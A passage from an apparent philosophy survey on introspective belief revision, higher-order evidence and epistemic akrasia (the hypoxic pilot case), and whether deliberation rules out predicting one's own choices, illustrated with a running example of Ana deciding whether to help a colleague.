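which means that Ana now believes that she did not believe r before. Success gives B₁r, and positive introspection gives B₁B₁r, so she also believes that she believes r now. These are all compatible. For a contradiction she would have to believe that she does not believe r *now*, or B₁¬B₁r, and this no longer follows.

The same distinction makes the Moore sentence harmless. Ana learns r ∧ ¬B₀r, which remains true however long she believes it.

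Lindström and Rabinowicz's later solution uses a "two-dimensional" semantics instead of times. It separates the state in which a person has a belief from the state that the belief is about. These are usually the same, but after learning something, a person has beliefs about their earlier state as well as their present one. Johan van Benthem's approach, from dynamic epistemic logic, separates what a person believes *on the condition that* r from what they would believe *after learning* r. Ana currently has no opinion about whether it is raining, and this is so even if it is raining. So on the condition that it is raining, she believes that she has no opinion about it. After learning that it is raining, she would no longer believe this.

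Enqvist and Olsson argue that these are essentially the same solution. They prove that van Benthem's system can be translated into Lindström and Rabinowicz's, and that system into Bonanno's, while preserving valid inferences. Researchers reached the solution from very different starting points, which Enqvist and Olsson take as a sign that it is a natural one.

### What happens to Success

A drawback of this solution is that Success no longer holds in its most obvious sense, which is that a person who learns something then believes it. After Ana learns that it is raining and that she does not believe it is raining, she should believe that both things were true before she learned them, but not that both are still true.

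In *DDL as an "Internalization" of Dynamic Belief Revision*, Baltag, Fiutek and Smets (2014) argue that logicians should therefore give up Success as a general rule, and they suggest two weaker versions. The first applies only to sentences that are not about the person's beliefs, such as sentences about rain. The second applies to every sentence but concerns only what the person now believes about how things were before the revision.

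In Lindström and Rabinowicz's two-dimensional semantics, the formula for Success is still valid for every sentence, but Baltag and colleagues reply that this is only because the formula's meaning has changed. It would naturally describe what Ana believes about her situation after learning something, but in this semantics it describes what she then believes about her earlier situation. Baltag and colleagues agree with the underlying analysis, so the dispute is mainly about notation. Theirs has the advantage of making the exception to Success obvious.

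They also criticise Lindström and Rabinowicz for first blaming Preservation instead of Success. This is fair about the Moore sentence, which causes a problem even without Preservation. But restricting Success would not have solved the original paradox, in which Ana learned only that it was raining. Even the restricted versions of Success require her to believe that it is raining, so she still has to give up the belief that she has no opinion. Preservation therefore needs an exception, in addition to the one that the Moore sentence requires for Success.

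However, the requirement of success cannot always be relaxed. In *Belief Change for Introspective Agents*, Lindström and Rabinowicz distinguish learning about an existing state from getting into a new one. They imagine instructing a computer to reorganise its beliefs so that it believes a given sentence about the state it ends up in. By definition, the computer succeeds only if it believes the sentence afterwards. If the sentence is "it is raining, and I do not believe that it is", the computer cannot do this without becoming inconsistent. Putting the sentence in the past tense does not help, because the instruction concerns the computer's beliefs once it has finished.

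### Which beliefs carry over

Distinguishing before from after removes the contradictions but does not fully determine what Ana should believe now. Lindström and Rabinowicz consider this the most serious drawback of their solution. Their rules cover what she should believe about her earlier state, and she needs further rules to carry these beliefs over to the present.

Beliefs about the outside world are easy to carry over when an agent revises her beliefs. Coming to believe something about the weather does not change the weather, so if Ana now believes that it was raining in Lund just before she heard the news, she can also believe that it is raining just after. Many of her beliefs about her own beliefs should carry over too, such as the belief that she believes the earth is round. But some should not, and Lindström and Rabinowicz have no general rule for telling which. According to the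 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, current as of July 2026, logicians still have no generally accepted way to extend AGM's operations to conditional or modal sentences, which include sentences about what someone believes.

Some of the answers are clear in Ana's case. Now that she has concluded the bid justifies an exception, she should stop believing that she has no opinion about it, but she can still believe that she had none when her colleague asked. She should also keep her belief that she reasons badly when she is tired, since reaching a conclusion at ten at night doesn't make it false. If anything, that belief gives her a reason to recheck the conclusion.

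## When an agent doubts the reasoning behind its own belief

If Ana rechecks her conclusion tonight, she will be just as tired as when she reached it. She could become less confident instead. But her tiredness has no bearing on how important the bid is or what she owes her colleague, so it is not obvious why being tired should change her mind about either. Epistemologists usually study this problem with a case that has a correct answer to calculate.

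### The pilot's options

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, Aisha is flying an unpressurised plane and wants to know whether she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She knows that her dials, gauges and maps support one answer or the other to a degree of 0.99. She does the calculation and concludes that she has enough, which is what the evidence in fact supports. Then she notices that she is high enough to be at risk of hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs people's reasoning while leaving them feeling clear-headed. She knows that pilots who do such calculations at this altitude get them right only half the time.

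Her altitude is higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how well someone has reasoned or what their evidence supports. It doesn't bear directly on how much fuel is in the tank, and a colleague on the ground who did the same calculation would have no reason to doubt the answer. More familiar evidence that undermines a belief works differently. If a wall looks red and you learn that a red light is shining on it, you lose your reason to think the wall is red, and so does everyone else relying on how it looked. You can still see that your original belief was sensible, whereas Aisha can't be sure that her readings ever supported her conclusion.

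Aisha could lower her confidence that she has enough fuel, perhaps to 0.5. She could instead dismiss the doubt and remain confident both that she has enough fuel and that her evidence supports this. Or she could side with the level-splitters and be epistemically akratic, staying confident that she has enough fuel while believing that her evidence may well not support that confidence.

Dismissing the doubt seems dogmatic. It would be irresponsible for Aisha to set off across the Pacific with a plane full of passengers based on that calculation. She might tell herself that hypoxia can't have affected her, since she reached the conclusion that the evidence supports, but she would be relying on the calculation she has reason to doubt. Many philosophers therefore think that she must set the calculation aside when judging how far to trust it.

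### Breaking a rule of evidence

Lowering her confidence looks like the sensible choice, but it is surprisingly hard to fit into a theory of rationality. Lasonen-Aarnio (2013), in *Higher-order evidence and the limits of defeat*, argues that the attempt leads to a puzzle. Her own example involves perception, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a simpler version in which Aisha's readings entail that she has enough fuel:

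1. Aisha's readings entail that she has enough fuel.
2. When she learns about the risk of hypoxia, she gains evidence and loses none, so her total evidence still entails it.
3. Rationality requires people to believe what their evidence entails.
4. So rationality still requires Aisha to believe that she has enough fuel.
5. But now that she knows about the risk, rationality requires her to suspend judgement.
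6. So rationality requires her to violate one of its own requirements.

One could add an exception to the rule in step 3, so that people must believe what their evidence entails unless they have reason to doubt their reasoning. Lasonen-Aarnio objects that people can also have reason to doubt whether they have applied the amended rule correctly, so the amended rule would need an exception too. Ranking the rules leads to the same problem with the highest rule, or with whatever rule determines the ranking. Either the exceptions never end, or there is some rule that people must follow whatever doubts they have about it.

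That rule might be an "Über-rule" that specifies the right response to every possible situation. Lasonen-Aarnio thinks such a rule would be too complex for anyone to grasp. She also asks why, if we accept that one rule is immune to doubt, we shouldn't say the same of the original rule about entailment. She concludes that Aisha's doubt doesn't defeat her belief.

Darren Bradley defends the Über-rule, and Conee, in *Higher-Order Defeat and Withholding Judgment*, argues that some theories of how such doubts defeat beliefs escape Lasonen-Aarnio's main argument. A fairly natural answer to her question is that the rule about entailment gives the wrong result for Aisha, and a rule with an exception for impaired reasoning avoids this. Step 3 needs qualification anyway, because evidence can entail obscure theorems that nobody could be expected to notice. If the requirement covers only what people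 can reliably work out, hypoxia may release Aisha from it. She might be unsure whether it does, but people can be subject to a rule without being sure how it applies to them.

Others accept that the requirements conflict. In *Higher-Order Defeat Without Epistemic Dilemmas*, Skipper describes the second stage of Lasonen-Aarnio's argument as the claim that there seems to be no satisfactory way to avoid such dilemmas. David Christensen accepts them, and holds that Aisha will violate some requirement whatever she does, but that lowering her confidence is still her best response. He then has to explain what makes it best.

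Miriam Schoenfield's earlier work offers an answer that distinguishes the best plan to follow from the best plan to make. Someone who needs to leave home at 10:30 but always runs late would do best if they actually followed the plan "leave at 10:30", but they would do better to make the plan "leave at 10". Similarly, Aisha's beliefs would be most accurate if she perfectly followed a plan to believe what her readings support. But if she might be hypoxic, she can expect to do better by planning to lower her confidence. Sophie Horowitz objects that, if consequences are what matter, "have a sandwich before reasoning" could also be an excellent plan, even though it isn't really a rule about evidence.

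### Certifying oneself

If Lasonen-Aarnio is right, Aisha should stay confident about the fuel. But the risk of hypoxia is still good evidence that she may have reasoned badly. Level-splitters accept both points. Some of them, including Allen Coates and Brian Weatherson, argue that a norm does not stop applying to people just because they have evidence that they violated it.

Horowitz replies that this would allow absurd reasoning, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on self-doubt explains. Aisha would have to think that if her evidence did not support her belief, she had probably been lucky. She might even be grateful for the hypoxia, since without it she would have evaluated her evidence correctly and reached a false conclusion.

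An example shows how much luck this would take. Suppose Aisha is 0.99 confident that she has enough fuel but only 0.5 confident that her evidence supports this. She must then assign a probability of at least 0.49 to the possibility that she has enough fuel and also has strong evidence that she doesn't. Yet evidence that strong should mislead her only about once in a hundred times.

She could also use her beliefs as evidence that she is reliable. Suppose she does ten such calculations at this altitude and is 0.99 confident of each answer. When she reviews her record, she will expect nearly all of them to be right. A pilot who was right only half the time would have about one chance in a thousand of getting all ten right, so Aisha can conclude, without checking any answer independently, that hypoxia has not affected her. This reasoning is called bootstrapping, and Horowitz argues that anyone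 who allows akrasia in a case like Aisha's has to allow bootstrapping too.

If Aisha may be confident of each answer and knows which answers she gave, her last step is only counting, which answers a level-splitter who objects that it is circular. Lasonen-Aarnio's later work suggests a different defence, that Aisha responds correctly to her evidence but shows a bad disposition, since pilots who ignore such warnings will often ignore good ones. This helps explain why she seems reckless, but she may still compile the record.

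### Whether akrasia can be rational

Titelbaum, in *Rationality's Fixed Point*, takes it as a premise that akrasia is irrational. More precisely, rationality never permits people to have an attitude together with the belief that rationality forbids that attitude in their situation. The principle has wide scope, but Titelbaum derives a surprisingly strong conclusion from it:

1. Suppose that, in some situation, rationality requires a certain attitude but permits people to believe that it forbids that attitude.
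2. Then at least one fully rational state of mind in that situation includes the mistaken belief.
3. If this state of mind lacks the attitude, it lacks something that rationality requires, so it is not fully rational.
4. If it includes the attitude, it is akratic, so it is not fully rational either.
5. So no such situation is possible.

Titelbaum extends this argument to other mistakes about what rationality requires, including what it requires in other people's situations. The result is the Fixed Point Thesis: "Mistakes about the requirements of rationality are mistakes of rationality". The thesis covers only truths that people can know by reflection, so Aisha could misread a gauge without being irrational. But if rationality requires her to be confident about the fuel, no evidence about hypoxia could make it rational for her to believe that rationality forbids that confidence.

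The thesis rules out this kind of level-splitting, but it does not by itself rule out lowering her confidence, because the risk of hypoxia might change what rationality requires. But Titelbaum sympathizes with those who dismiss the doubt. He thinks that when two equally informed and rational people disagree, whichever of them originally evaluated the evidence correctly should keep their original opinion.

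Weatherson offers a counterexample to the ban on akrasia. Frances rightly believes that people may lie to prevent a murder, until Kantian professors give her strong grounds for thinking that lying is always wrong. A man with an axe then asks where her flatmate is. Weatherson thinks that Frances should lie and should also believe that lying is wrong. Titelbaum replies that any reason to believe the professors, such as how carefully they have thought about ethics, is also a reason to act as they advise. This makes it harder to separate what Frances should believe from what she should do. But if the two can't be separated, then either it is irrational for her to lie to the man with the axe or she has reason to reject what the experts told her, and both conclusions are uncomfortable.

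Dorst (2018), in *Higher-Order Uncertainty*, argues, by contrast, that if it can be rational to be uncertain about what is rational, then akrasia can be rational too. Such uncertainty seems common. Two equally capable jurors might hear the same evidence and disagree so sharply that one of them must be irrational. Neither can reasonably be certain that the other is the irrational one. So even before they compare opinions, each should allow that her own might be irrational.

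To apply the ban on akrasia to credences, Dorst imagines a bar marked from 0 to 1. You place a weight at each credence you think might be rational, in proportion to how likely you think it is to be the rational one. Your own credence should be the point where the bar balances, which is the probability-weighted average of those credences. For example, if you think the rational credence in rain is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.6, yours should be 0.5.

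This seems reasonable, but Dorst has a counterexample. You and Selena have the same evidence, and exactly one of you is rational. Selena is 0.9 confident that she is the rational one. You are more modest and give each possibility a credence of 0.5. Your expectation of the rational credence in "Selena is rational" is therefore:

(0.5 × 0.9) + (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.7

Your credence is 0.5, so you violate the requirement even if you are the rational one. You could make the two numbers match by raising your credence to about 0.83. But you know the rational credence is either 0.5 or 0.9, so you would then be certain that yours was irrational.

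Dorst uses a theorem by Dov Samet to show that the problem is general. Anyone who knows that rationality requires this match must be certain that they should have no doubts about which credences are rational. So if such doubts can be rational, the requirement is false.

Titelbaum and Dorst do not quite contradict each other. Titelbaum holds that it is irrational to have an attitude while believing that rationality forbids it, whereas your mismatch with Selena is between a credence and an average. Dorst accepts that more extreme akrasia, such as being confident that it will rain while being confident that you shouldn't be, may still be irrational, but thinks that this needs a different explanation. Still, it is hard to keep the two positions from conflicting. If evidence can make it rational to have a slight doubt about what rationality requires, it is unclear why more evidence of the same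 kind could never make it rational to believe something false about what it requires.

Horowitz also allows some akrasia. Suppose Chloe looks at an unmarked clock whose minute hand is at 20. She can't tell exactly where the hand is, so she should be most confident of 20 and less confident of 19 and 21. But if the hand were at 19 or 21, her present credence in 20 would be too high. She can therefore work out that this credence may be too high and can't be too low, yet she seems to have no reason to lower it. In this odd case, Chloe can predict that the rational credence will not be a good guide to the truth. Aisha's case is different, because what her readings support is a good guide to how much fuel she has.

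### How far to lower confidence

If Aisha should lower her confidence, she needs to know by how much. Roush, in *Second Guessing*, proposes a rule that applies to anyone with evidence about their own reliability. Suppose your credence in q is x, and you learn that q has an objective probability of y when your credence in it is x. You should then change your credence to y. In symbols, where P is your credence and PR is objective probability:

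P(q | P(q) = x and PR(q | P(q) = x) = y) = y

Roush derives this from the Principal Principle, which requires people's credences to match what they take the objective probabilities to be. Aisha is 0.99 confident that she has enough fuel. Pilots at her altitude get such calculations right half the time, so suppose she concludes that the probability of having enough fuel, given her 0.99 confidence, is 0.5. The Principal Principle then requires her to lower her credence to 0.5. If she had learned instead that she was underconfident, she should have raised it.

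The example depends on how likely she was to have enough fuel in the first place. Suppose the probability was 0.8 before she looked at the dials. If her calculation is no better than a coin toss, its result should make no difference:

(0.8 × 0.5) ÷ (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.8

So Aisha should go back to the credence she had before the calculation, which doesn't have to be 0.5. This is consistent with Roush's rule because y is the probability that she has enough fuel given everything relevant she knows, not just the share of calculations that pilots get right.

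Critics often complain that rules of this kind give people no credit for reasoning well. Suppose Aisha's co-pilot misinterprets the same readings and becomes confident that there is *not* enough fuel. If each learns that conclusions like theirs are right 60 per cent of the time, each should have a credence of 0.6 in their own answer, although only Aisha reasoned correctly. Christensen replies to a similar objection that we can still distinguish between them, because someone who took every step properly is more rational than someone who made a mistake and then responded well to the doubt. This seems right, and the co-pilot could hardly use a rule that applied only to people who had made no mistakes.

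Roush's rule also requires people to have less than perfect knowledge of their own credences. If Aisha were certain, and right, that her credence was 0.99, the rule would imply that it was also 0.5. Roush sees no problem here, because what someone believes is an empirical matter, like how many people have swine flu, and rationality doesn't require perfect knowledge of either.

The doubts may also never end. Once Aisha's credence is 0.5, she can ask how reliable she is when her credence is 0.5, and so on. Roush answers that Aisha should apply the rule again only if she has new evidence about herself. That evidence would now come from cases in which a similar doubt moved her from 0.99 to 0.5. She probably has few such cases, and would have even fewer for a third adjustment. Roush thinks chronic second-guessers miss this because they assume they are asking the same question each time.

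Ana runs out of evidence even sooner. She believes her judgement is poor late at night, but she has no record of how often her late-night conclusions about favours and deadlines are right. She therefore has a reason to be less confident but cannot calculate how much less.

### Reasoning as an instrument

Roush compares people to thermometers, which we trust only as far as we think they are reliable. Schoenfield (2025) argues in *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* that the comparison fails if the doubt is really about what is rational.

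In Schoenfield's version of the case, a cargo pilot is flying from London to Philadelphia when her employer asks whether she has enough fuel to reach Los Angeles. Her initial credence that she does is 0.5. She reads the dials, reasons correctly that they support a high credence, and then hears from ground control that she has been hypoxic. On the standard Bayesian theory, her new credence should equal her earlier credence conditional on learning all this. Before boarding, she would have thought that such readings made it likely that she could reach Los Angeles, even if she was hypoxic when she read them. The standard theory therefore seems to require her to ignore the warning.

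A faulty thermometer doesn't raise this problem, because we know in advance that its readings are weaker evidence if it is faulty. So perhaps the pilot should treat her judgement about what the dials support as a reading too. Before she reasons, she is 0.5 confident that they support "enough fuel" and 0.5 confident that they support "not enough". Her judgement then raises her confidence in the first possibility, and the warning returns it to 0.5.

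The problem lies in the starting point. If it is rational to be evenly divided about which answer the dials support, then it is also rational, given only the dials, to be evenly divided about the fuel. The dials by themselves then support neither answer. The pilot can work this out, so she can no longer sensibly judge that they support one. Schoenfield traces the problem to using rationality both as what the pilot is trying to measure and as the standard for how she should use the measurement.

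Schoenfield suggests treating the pilot as having two kinds of credence, rather than as being uncertain about rationality. Her instantaneous credence is the one she would report within a few seconds, and her reflective credence is the one she would reach after careful thought. The idea draws on fragmentation, the view that a mind stores several bodies of belief. Before reasoning, the pilot doesn't know what her reflective credence will be, but she expects it to be a good guide. When she hears about the hypoxia, she stops treating it as one, just as she would with a faulty thermometer.

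Schoenfield calls this a sketch, and it explains what people do when they doubt themselves rather than what an ideally rational agent would do. If it is correct, it would also weaken Dorst's case, because he uses hypoxia as an example of rational uncertainty about what is rational. He could still use the example of the jurors.

The more common higher-order evidence is, the more of the standard theory is at risk. Brian Hedden and Dorst have argued that almost all evidence is partly higher-order. If the Bayesian rules fail whenever such evidence is present, they almost always fail. Elmitt (2026) replies that this conclusion rests on confusing two kinds of higher-order evidence, and that Hedden and Dorst can be right without the rules failing so widely.

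### When the rule applies to itself

Anyone who thinks Aisha should lower her confidence accepts some rule of self-doubt, such as "become less confident of a belief when you have good reason to doubt the reasoning behind it". But this rule can apply to itself. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sam believes the rule and then gets evidence that he reasoned badly about it, perhaps by learning that equally thoughtful people reject it, so by his own rule he should become less confident of the rule.

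If the agent gives up the rule and also undoes the changes of mind he made because of it, he ends up believing the rule again, because giving it up was one of those changes. He then has the same reason to doubt it as before, and the cycle starts over.

Adam Elga's solution is to exempt the rule from itself, so that Sam should doubt his other beliefs but not this one. Titelbaum argues that exempting each rule from itself is not enough, because rules can also undermine one another. Suppose someone should believe what she sees, what people tell her and what follows from her beliefs, except where this contradicts the rule she is applying. She sees that she has hands. Someone then tells her, "Either rationality forbids you to believe what people tell you, or you have no hands." She believes this, since it doesn't contradict the rule about testimony. But together with what she sees, it implies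 that rationality forbids her to believe it.

Titelbaum's remedy is for every rule to make an exception for anything that contradicts a truth about what rationality requires, provided people can know that truth by reflection. This exception would protect Sam's rule if the rule is true, but it might protect too much. People can arguably know by reflection how strongly a given set of readings supports a conclusion. If so, the warning about hypoxia could not make it rational for Aisha to believe that her readings fail to support her conclusion when they do support it.

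Christensen's solution is for Sam to keep following the rule even while he doubts it. The cycle starts only if people must stop following a rule once they doubt it, and the rule of self-doubt does not require that. But Sam will then have beliefs whose rationality he doubts, which is a form of akrasia. Christensen accepts this, so even a defender of lowering confidence may have to allow some of what Horowitz objects to in level-splitting.

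Ana's case is easier than Sam's because she doubts only the reasoning she does when tired. If she formed that doubt when she was well rested, she can rely on it without trusting tonight's reasoning. But unless she also settled in advance how much to discount her conclusion, she would have to decide that tonight.

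## Whether an agent can predict an act while deciding on it

Ana has concluded that she should accept, but has not yet decided to. This afternoon her credence that she would refuse the next late request was 0.9, and her record has not changed since. If she now decides to accept, the decision seems to contradict her prediction. Wolfgang Spohn would deny this, as would Levi (2007) in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*. On their view, a person who is deciding should have no credences about which act she will choose, so Ana has no prediction for her decision to contradict.

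In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, Rabinowicz separates a weak thesis from a strong one. The weak thesis is that people who are choosing do not give any of their options a probability of 0 or 1. The strong thesis is that they give their options no probabilities at all. Levi accepts the strong thesis, with the trivial exception that Ana can be certain she will either accept or refuse. The restriction covers only the choice she is making now, so she may still predict what she will choose next week, and her colleague may predict what she will choose tonight.

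### Credences that do no work

One argument for the strong thesis is that act credences are useless for making a choice. Suppose Ana thinks the bid has a 0.7 chance of winning if she helps and a 0.4 chance if she doesn't. Winning is worth 100 to her, and losing the evening costs her 10. Helping is then worth 0.7 × 100 − 10 = 60, and not helping is worth 0.4 × 100 = 40. The calculation uses the probability of winning *if* she helps and *if* she doesn't, but not the probability that she will help. Spohn holds as a general principle that no adequate decision model should contain subjective probabilities for acts.

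Using the probability of one's own act to decide whether to do it also leads to trouble. In *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, White imagines someone who is deciding whether to get up and judges that they will probably stay in bed. If they treat this as a reason to get up, the reason disappears as it persuades them, because they become less likely to stay in bed. The prediction makes no more sense as a reason to stay in bed, because they can make it false just by getting up.

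This is a good argument for ignoring the prediction, but it doesn't show that Ana has stopped making it. She also has a credence about whether it is raining in Lund, which makes no difference to tonight's choice either. Levi concedes that people could have act credences while deliberating, but calls them a "useless epiphenomenon". He wants to do without them because he holds a pragmatist view on which the point of a probability judgement is to help calculate the value of options.

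Levi also thinks that the thesis would undermine a good deal of decision theory and game theory. Game theorists often assume that all the players know that they are all rational. Each player then knows that she will choose rationally, so if she can work out which options are irrational, she knows that she won't take them. Even the weak thesis rules out such knowledge. Rabinowicz expects less damage, because for most purposes it is enough for each player to believe that the *others* are rational.

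### Betting on one's own choice

The other main argument concerns how to measure credences. A common method is to find the price at which someone would be equally willing to buy or sell a bet. If Ana thinks $45 is a fair price for a bet that pays $100 if it rains, her betting rate is 45 ÷ 100, and her credence in rain is 0.45. The size of the bet shouldn't matter, so she should also consider $4.50 a fair price for one that pays $10.

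The method breaks down when the bet is on something she is deciding. Suppose that accepting is worth $4 more to Ana than refusing, and someone offers her bets that pay out if she refuses:

| Price | Payout if she refuses | Price ÷ payout | Net gain if she refuses | What she should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $15 | 0.67 | $5 | Buy the bet and refuse |
| $4 | $6 | 0.67 | $2 | Leave the bet and accept |
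| $90 | $95 | 0.95 | $5 | Buy the bet and refuse |

The first two bets, which follow Rabinowicz's reconstruction of Spohn's argument, offer the same odds, but she should buy only one of them. She should also buy the third, though its odds are much worse. Because she can make sure that she wins, all that matters is whether the net gain exceeds $4. So we can't infer from her willingness to bet how likely she thinks she is to refuse.

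Levi's version uses a bet on the option she prefers. Suppose the bet pays $10 if she accepts. She can buy it for $9, accept, and gain a dollar, and even at $10 she loses nothing. So her fair price is $10 and her betting rate is 1. If betting rates measure credences, she is certain that she will accept. But by the weak thesis, an option she is certain she won't take is not open to her, so accepting is her only option. The same reasoning applies to every choice, so nobody with act credences would ever have an irrational option, and principles of rational choice would have nothing to rule out. Levi avoids this result by giving up the assumption that deliberating agents have act credences.

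Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, offer a simpler diagnosis. They start from Frank Ramsey's 1920s theory of how to infer people's credences from their choices among bets. A bet on what someone is about to do just adds a reward to one of their options. If you offer somebody ten dollars to open a window, you learn from their response whether they want ten dollars more than a closed window, but not how likely they had thought they were to open it.

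Rabinowicz objects that buying a bet on an act is not the same as deciding to perform the act. If Ana has any doubt that she will accept after buying the bet, she would be unwise to pay $10 for a chance of winning $10. Levi has shown only that she should be willing to buy the bet *and* accept. Similarly, a driver stuck behind a slow lorry may be willing to change lanes and accelerate, but unwilling to accelerate if they have some doubt that they will change lanes.

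Levi replies that the driver's doubt does not apply to the case he describes. Once someone offers Ana the bet, she has four options, one of which is to buy it and accept. If that is really an option, she can be sure that if she chooses it, she will do both. She could consider the bet on its own only if accepting were not under her control, and then she would not be deliberating about whether to accept. Levi agrees that people may predict acts they are not deliberating about.

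This answers the objection about the bet, but it also shows that the argument establishes little. If Ana controls the outcome, her betting price can't measure her credence. It would follow that she has no credence only if credences were just dispositions to bet, and there are good reasons to doubt that. Water still has a temperature even if the thermometer heats it. Rabinowicz points out that the offer of a bet can change people's credences even about events they don't control, since they may suspect that the bookmaker knows something. Eriksson and Rabinowicz, in *The interference problem for the betting interpretation of degrees of belief*, argue more generally that degrees of belief cannot be interpreted as betting rates.

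### What disappears during deliberation

In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek argues that the strong thesis has implausible consequences even apart from betting. Suppose you are choosing between red and white wine at a restaurant that also serves port and shots of petrol. You are uncertain what you will choose, and probability is our best theory of uncertainty, so it would be natural to have credences about your choice. You can certainly judge that you are more likely to have red wine than red wine followed by port, and that both are more likely than drinking a shot of petrol. A defender of the thesis might reply that you aren't seriously deliberating about the petrol, but the comparison involving port is harder to dismiss, since you can't have red wine followed by port without having red wine.

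An agent who has no credences about the acts he is deliberating on must also lack credences about things that depend on those acts. In another of Hájek's examples, someone is choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, and believes that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he has no credence that he will go to Iraq, he can't have one that she will worry. In a third example, someone studies an agent's options, tastes and habits, forms credences about what the agent will choose, and then discovers that they are that agent. It would be strange if all those credences immediately vanished.

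Hájek also rejects Levi's worry that act credences would make principles of choice empty. Rational people need not be certain that they are rational. Even if they were, they might have to work out which option was rational, and until then they could not rule out the others. People can also be certain that they won't do something they are able to do. You may be sure that you won't order the petrol, but the waiter would bring it if you did.

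Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, answer the complaint about vanishing credences by comparing deliberation with other kinds of updating. (DARC is Hájek's acronym for the thesis that "Deliberation Annihilates Reflexive Credences".) In their example, Miss Marple was 75 per cent confident until lunch that the butler did it. At lunch she discovered new evidence, and she is now thinking it over. It would be misleading to report that she *is* 75 per cent confident, because her view is in flux. So is her view about anything that depends on the butler's guilt, such as whether the murderer will strike again. We don't usually find such gaps in a person's credences troubling.

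This comparison makes the gaps seem less odd, but it gives no reason to think that deliberation must produce them. One could equally say that Marple still has a credence and is in the middle of changing it. In an example from Hájek that fits this description better, someone is taking weeks to choose between two university jobs when one dean raises the salary by $10,000. It seems natural for them to become more confident that they will take that job, even though they are still deliberating.

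### Answering "will I?" by settling "shall I?"

Liu and Price's deeper argument relies on what philosophers call transparency. If someone asks whether you believe it is raining, you usually look out of the window rather than examine your own mind, and by deciding whether it is raining you also settle what you believe. Richard Moran, whose work they draw on, thinks the same is true of action. When someone asks what you are going to do, you normally answer by considering the reasons for each option and deciding what to do.

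In one example, the owner of a bed and breakfast asks a guest each morning whether he will have toast, and whether he expects to order it tomorrow. His forecasts are always wrong. After a week, the owner sarcastically asks whether he will have toast and whether he expects to order toast *today*. He has to answer the first question by making a decision, but the second asks for a prediction of that same decision, as if he were some other guest. He can sensibly answer it only by answering the first question again.

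Transparency also helps with a puzzle that Hájek raises. People who are deliberating seem to have more evidence than anyone else about what they will do, since only they can notice their own slight inclination towards the red wine. It would be odd if they were the only ones who couldn't have a credence about it. On Liu and Price's account, deliberators have a special way of knowing what they will do, which is by deciding. But while they are deciding, they can't also treat what they will do as a question to answer from evidence.

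The decision theorist Jim Joyce rejects the crowding-out thesis because he thinks that Levi relies on a mistaken view of how to measure belief, and that people need beliefs about their own decisions in order to deliberate. For instance, Ana could not regard accepting as up to her unless she believed that deciding to accept would lead her to do so. On Joyce's account, an intention is a kind of belief about what one will do that helps to make itself true, so Ana's belief that she will accept gets stronger as she makes up her mind. Liu and Price consider the dispute largely terminological, since they would call the same state a partly formed intention. They also point out that Joyce agrees with Levi on an important matter, since Joyce thinks that people who are still deliberating may legitimately ignore any evidence about what they are likely to do, and that it is always a fallacy to reason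 "I am likely to do this, so I should".

Liu and Price accept that an agent might keep a record of an earlier credence, or carry a phone that predicts their choices. They would not count the phone's prediction as the agent's own, because the phone does not share responsibility for the decision. This is reasonable, but it makes it harder to deny that Ana's decision conflicts with a prediction. She can still recall being 0.9 confident that she would refuse, and she still has the evidence that made her that confident. Saying that this credence no longer has any authority implies that her decision should prevail over it, but doesn't show that there was no conflict.

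*Deliberation and prediction*, by Vavova, defends the more moderate view that deliberation complicates prediction without making it impossible. Vavova thinks choices about wine are too easy to bring out the problem and prefers a case from Berislav Marušić. Someone is thinking of running a marathon, but has kept only 30 per cent of their past exercise resolutions. In a variation, they always keep their resolutions, but a lottery allocates places in the race, and they have a 30 per cent chance of winning one. A bookmaker should offer the same odds in both cases. However, the runner can decide to keep training but can't decide to win the lottery. If they bet against themselves in the first case, they would be treating something that is up to them as if it weren't.

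Vavova thinks the runner should still pay attention to the 30 per cent figure, because it shows how difficult the training will be. Longtime smokers who ignore the statistics on quitting may try to stop all at once, with no support and at a stressful time, and so guarantee that they fail. Vavova also cites an estimate that women hold only 16.6 per cent of full-time philosophy jobs, and asks what a woman entering the field should believe about her prospects. It seems wrong to tell her either to ignore the figure or to give up.

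It is less clear what the runner's credence should be. Vavova tentatively suggests that it could be more optimistic than the objective chance, because statistics about free agents' decisions do not bind them as a lottery's odds do. Alternatively, the statistics could be weaker evidence for outcomes within the runner's control. But the runner was also free to keep the earlier resolutions and still broke 70 per cent of them, so the figure already reflects that freedom.

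### Whether Professor Procrastinate should decline

Even the strong thesis allows predictions about later choices, and these predictions often cause the trouble. Professor Procrastinate has to decide today whether to agree to review a book, but he will decide over the coming weeks whether to write the review. Spohn's and Levi's arguments allow him to predict that he won't write it. It would be best for him to agree and write the review, and worst for him to agree and not write it. If he declines, someone else will write a less expert review.

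Suppose these outcomes are worth 10, 0 and 5, and he thinks he has a 0.2 chance of writing the review if he agrees to. Agreeing is then worth 0.2 × 10 = 2, so he should decline. He should agree only if his chance of writing it is above 0.5. The obvious objection is that he *could* write it, since no one is stopping him, and it seems too convenient that his own laziness should excuse him from the task.

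White takes this objection seriously. He imagines a friend who has come into a lot of money and says he will probably gamble it away at the track. When you suggest saving it, the friend agrees that this would be better but says you have missed the point, because he was only predicting what he will do. He is speculating about his own conduct when it is his to decide. One might conclude that people should never base their choices on predictions of what they will freely do.

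White thinks this would go too far. Suppose it would be nice to call your mother on Mother's Day, but only if you are kind to her, and you know from experience that you will probably say something cruel. You should arguably send an email instead. Marušić argues that predicting your own cruelty evades responsibility, because you treat a matter that is up to you as though it weren't. White replies that you are denying only that you can settle the matter *now*, since you may not keep today's resolution during the call. You can still accept that whatever you say will be your own choice and fault.

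Some uses of self-prediction remain objectionable. Pierre has learned a friend's embarrassing secret and knows that he is bad at keeping secrets. He reasons that since he will almost certainly reveal it eventually, he may as well do it tonight, when it will get a laugh. A calculation of expected value might support him, because a betrayal that gets a laugh is better than one that doesn't. White argues that the laugh was never a good enough reason to betray a friend, and that Pierre's expectation that he will do so anyway can't make it one. By contrast, your reason for sending the email, to avoid hurting your mother, is also a reason to call her and be kind.

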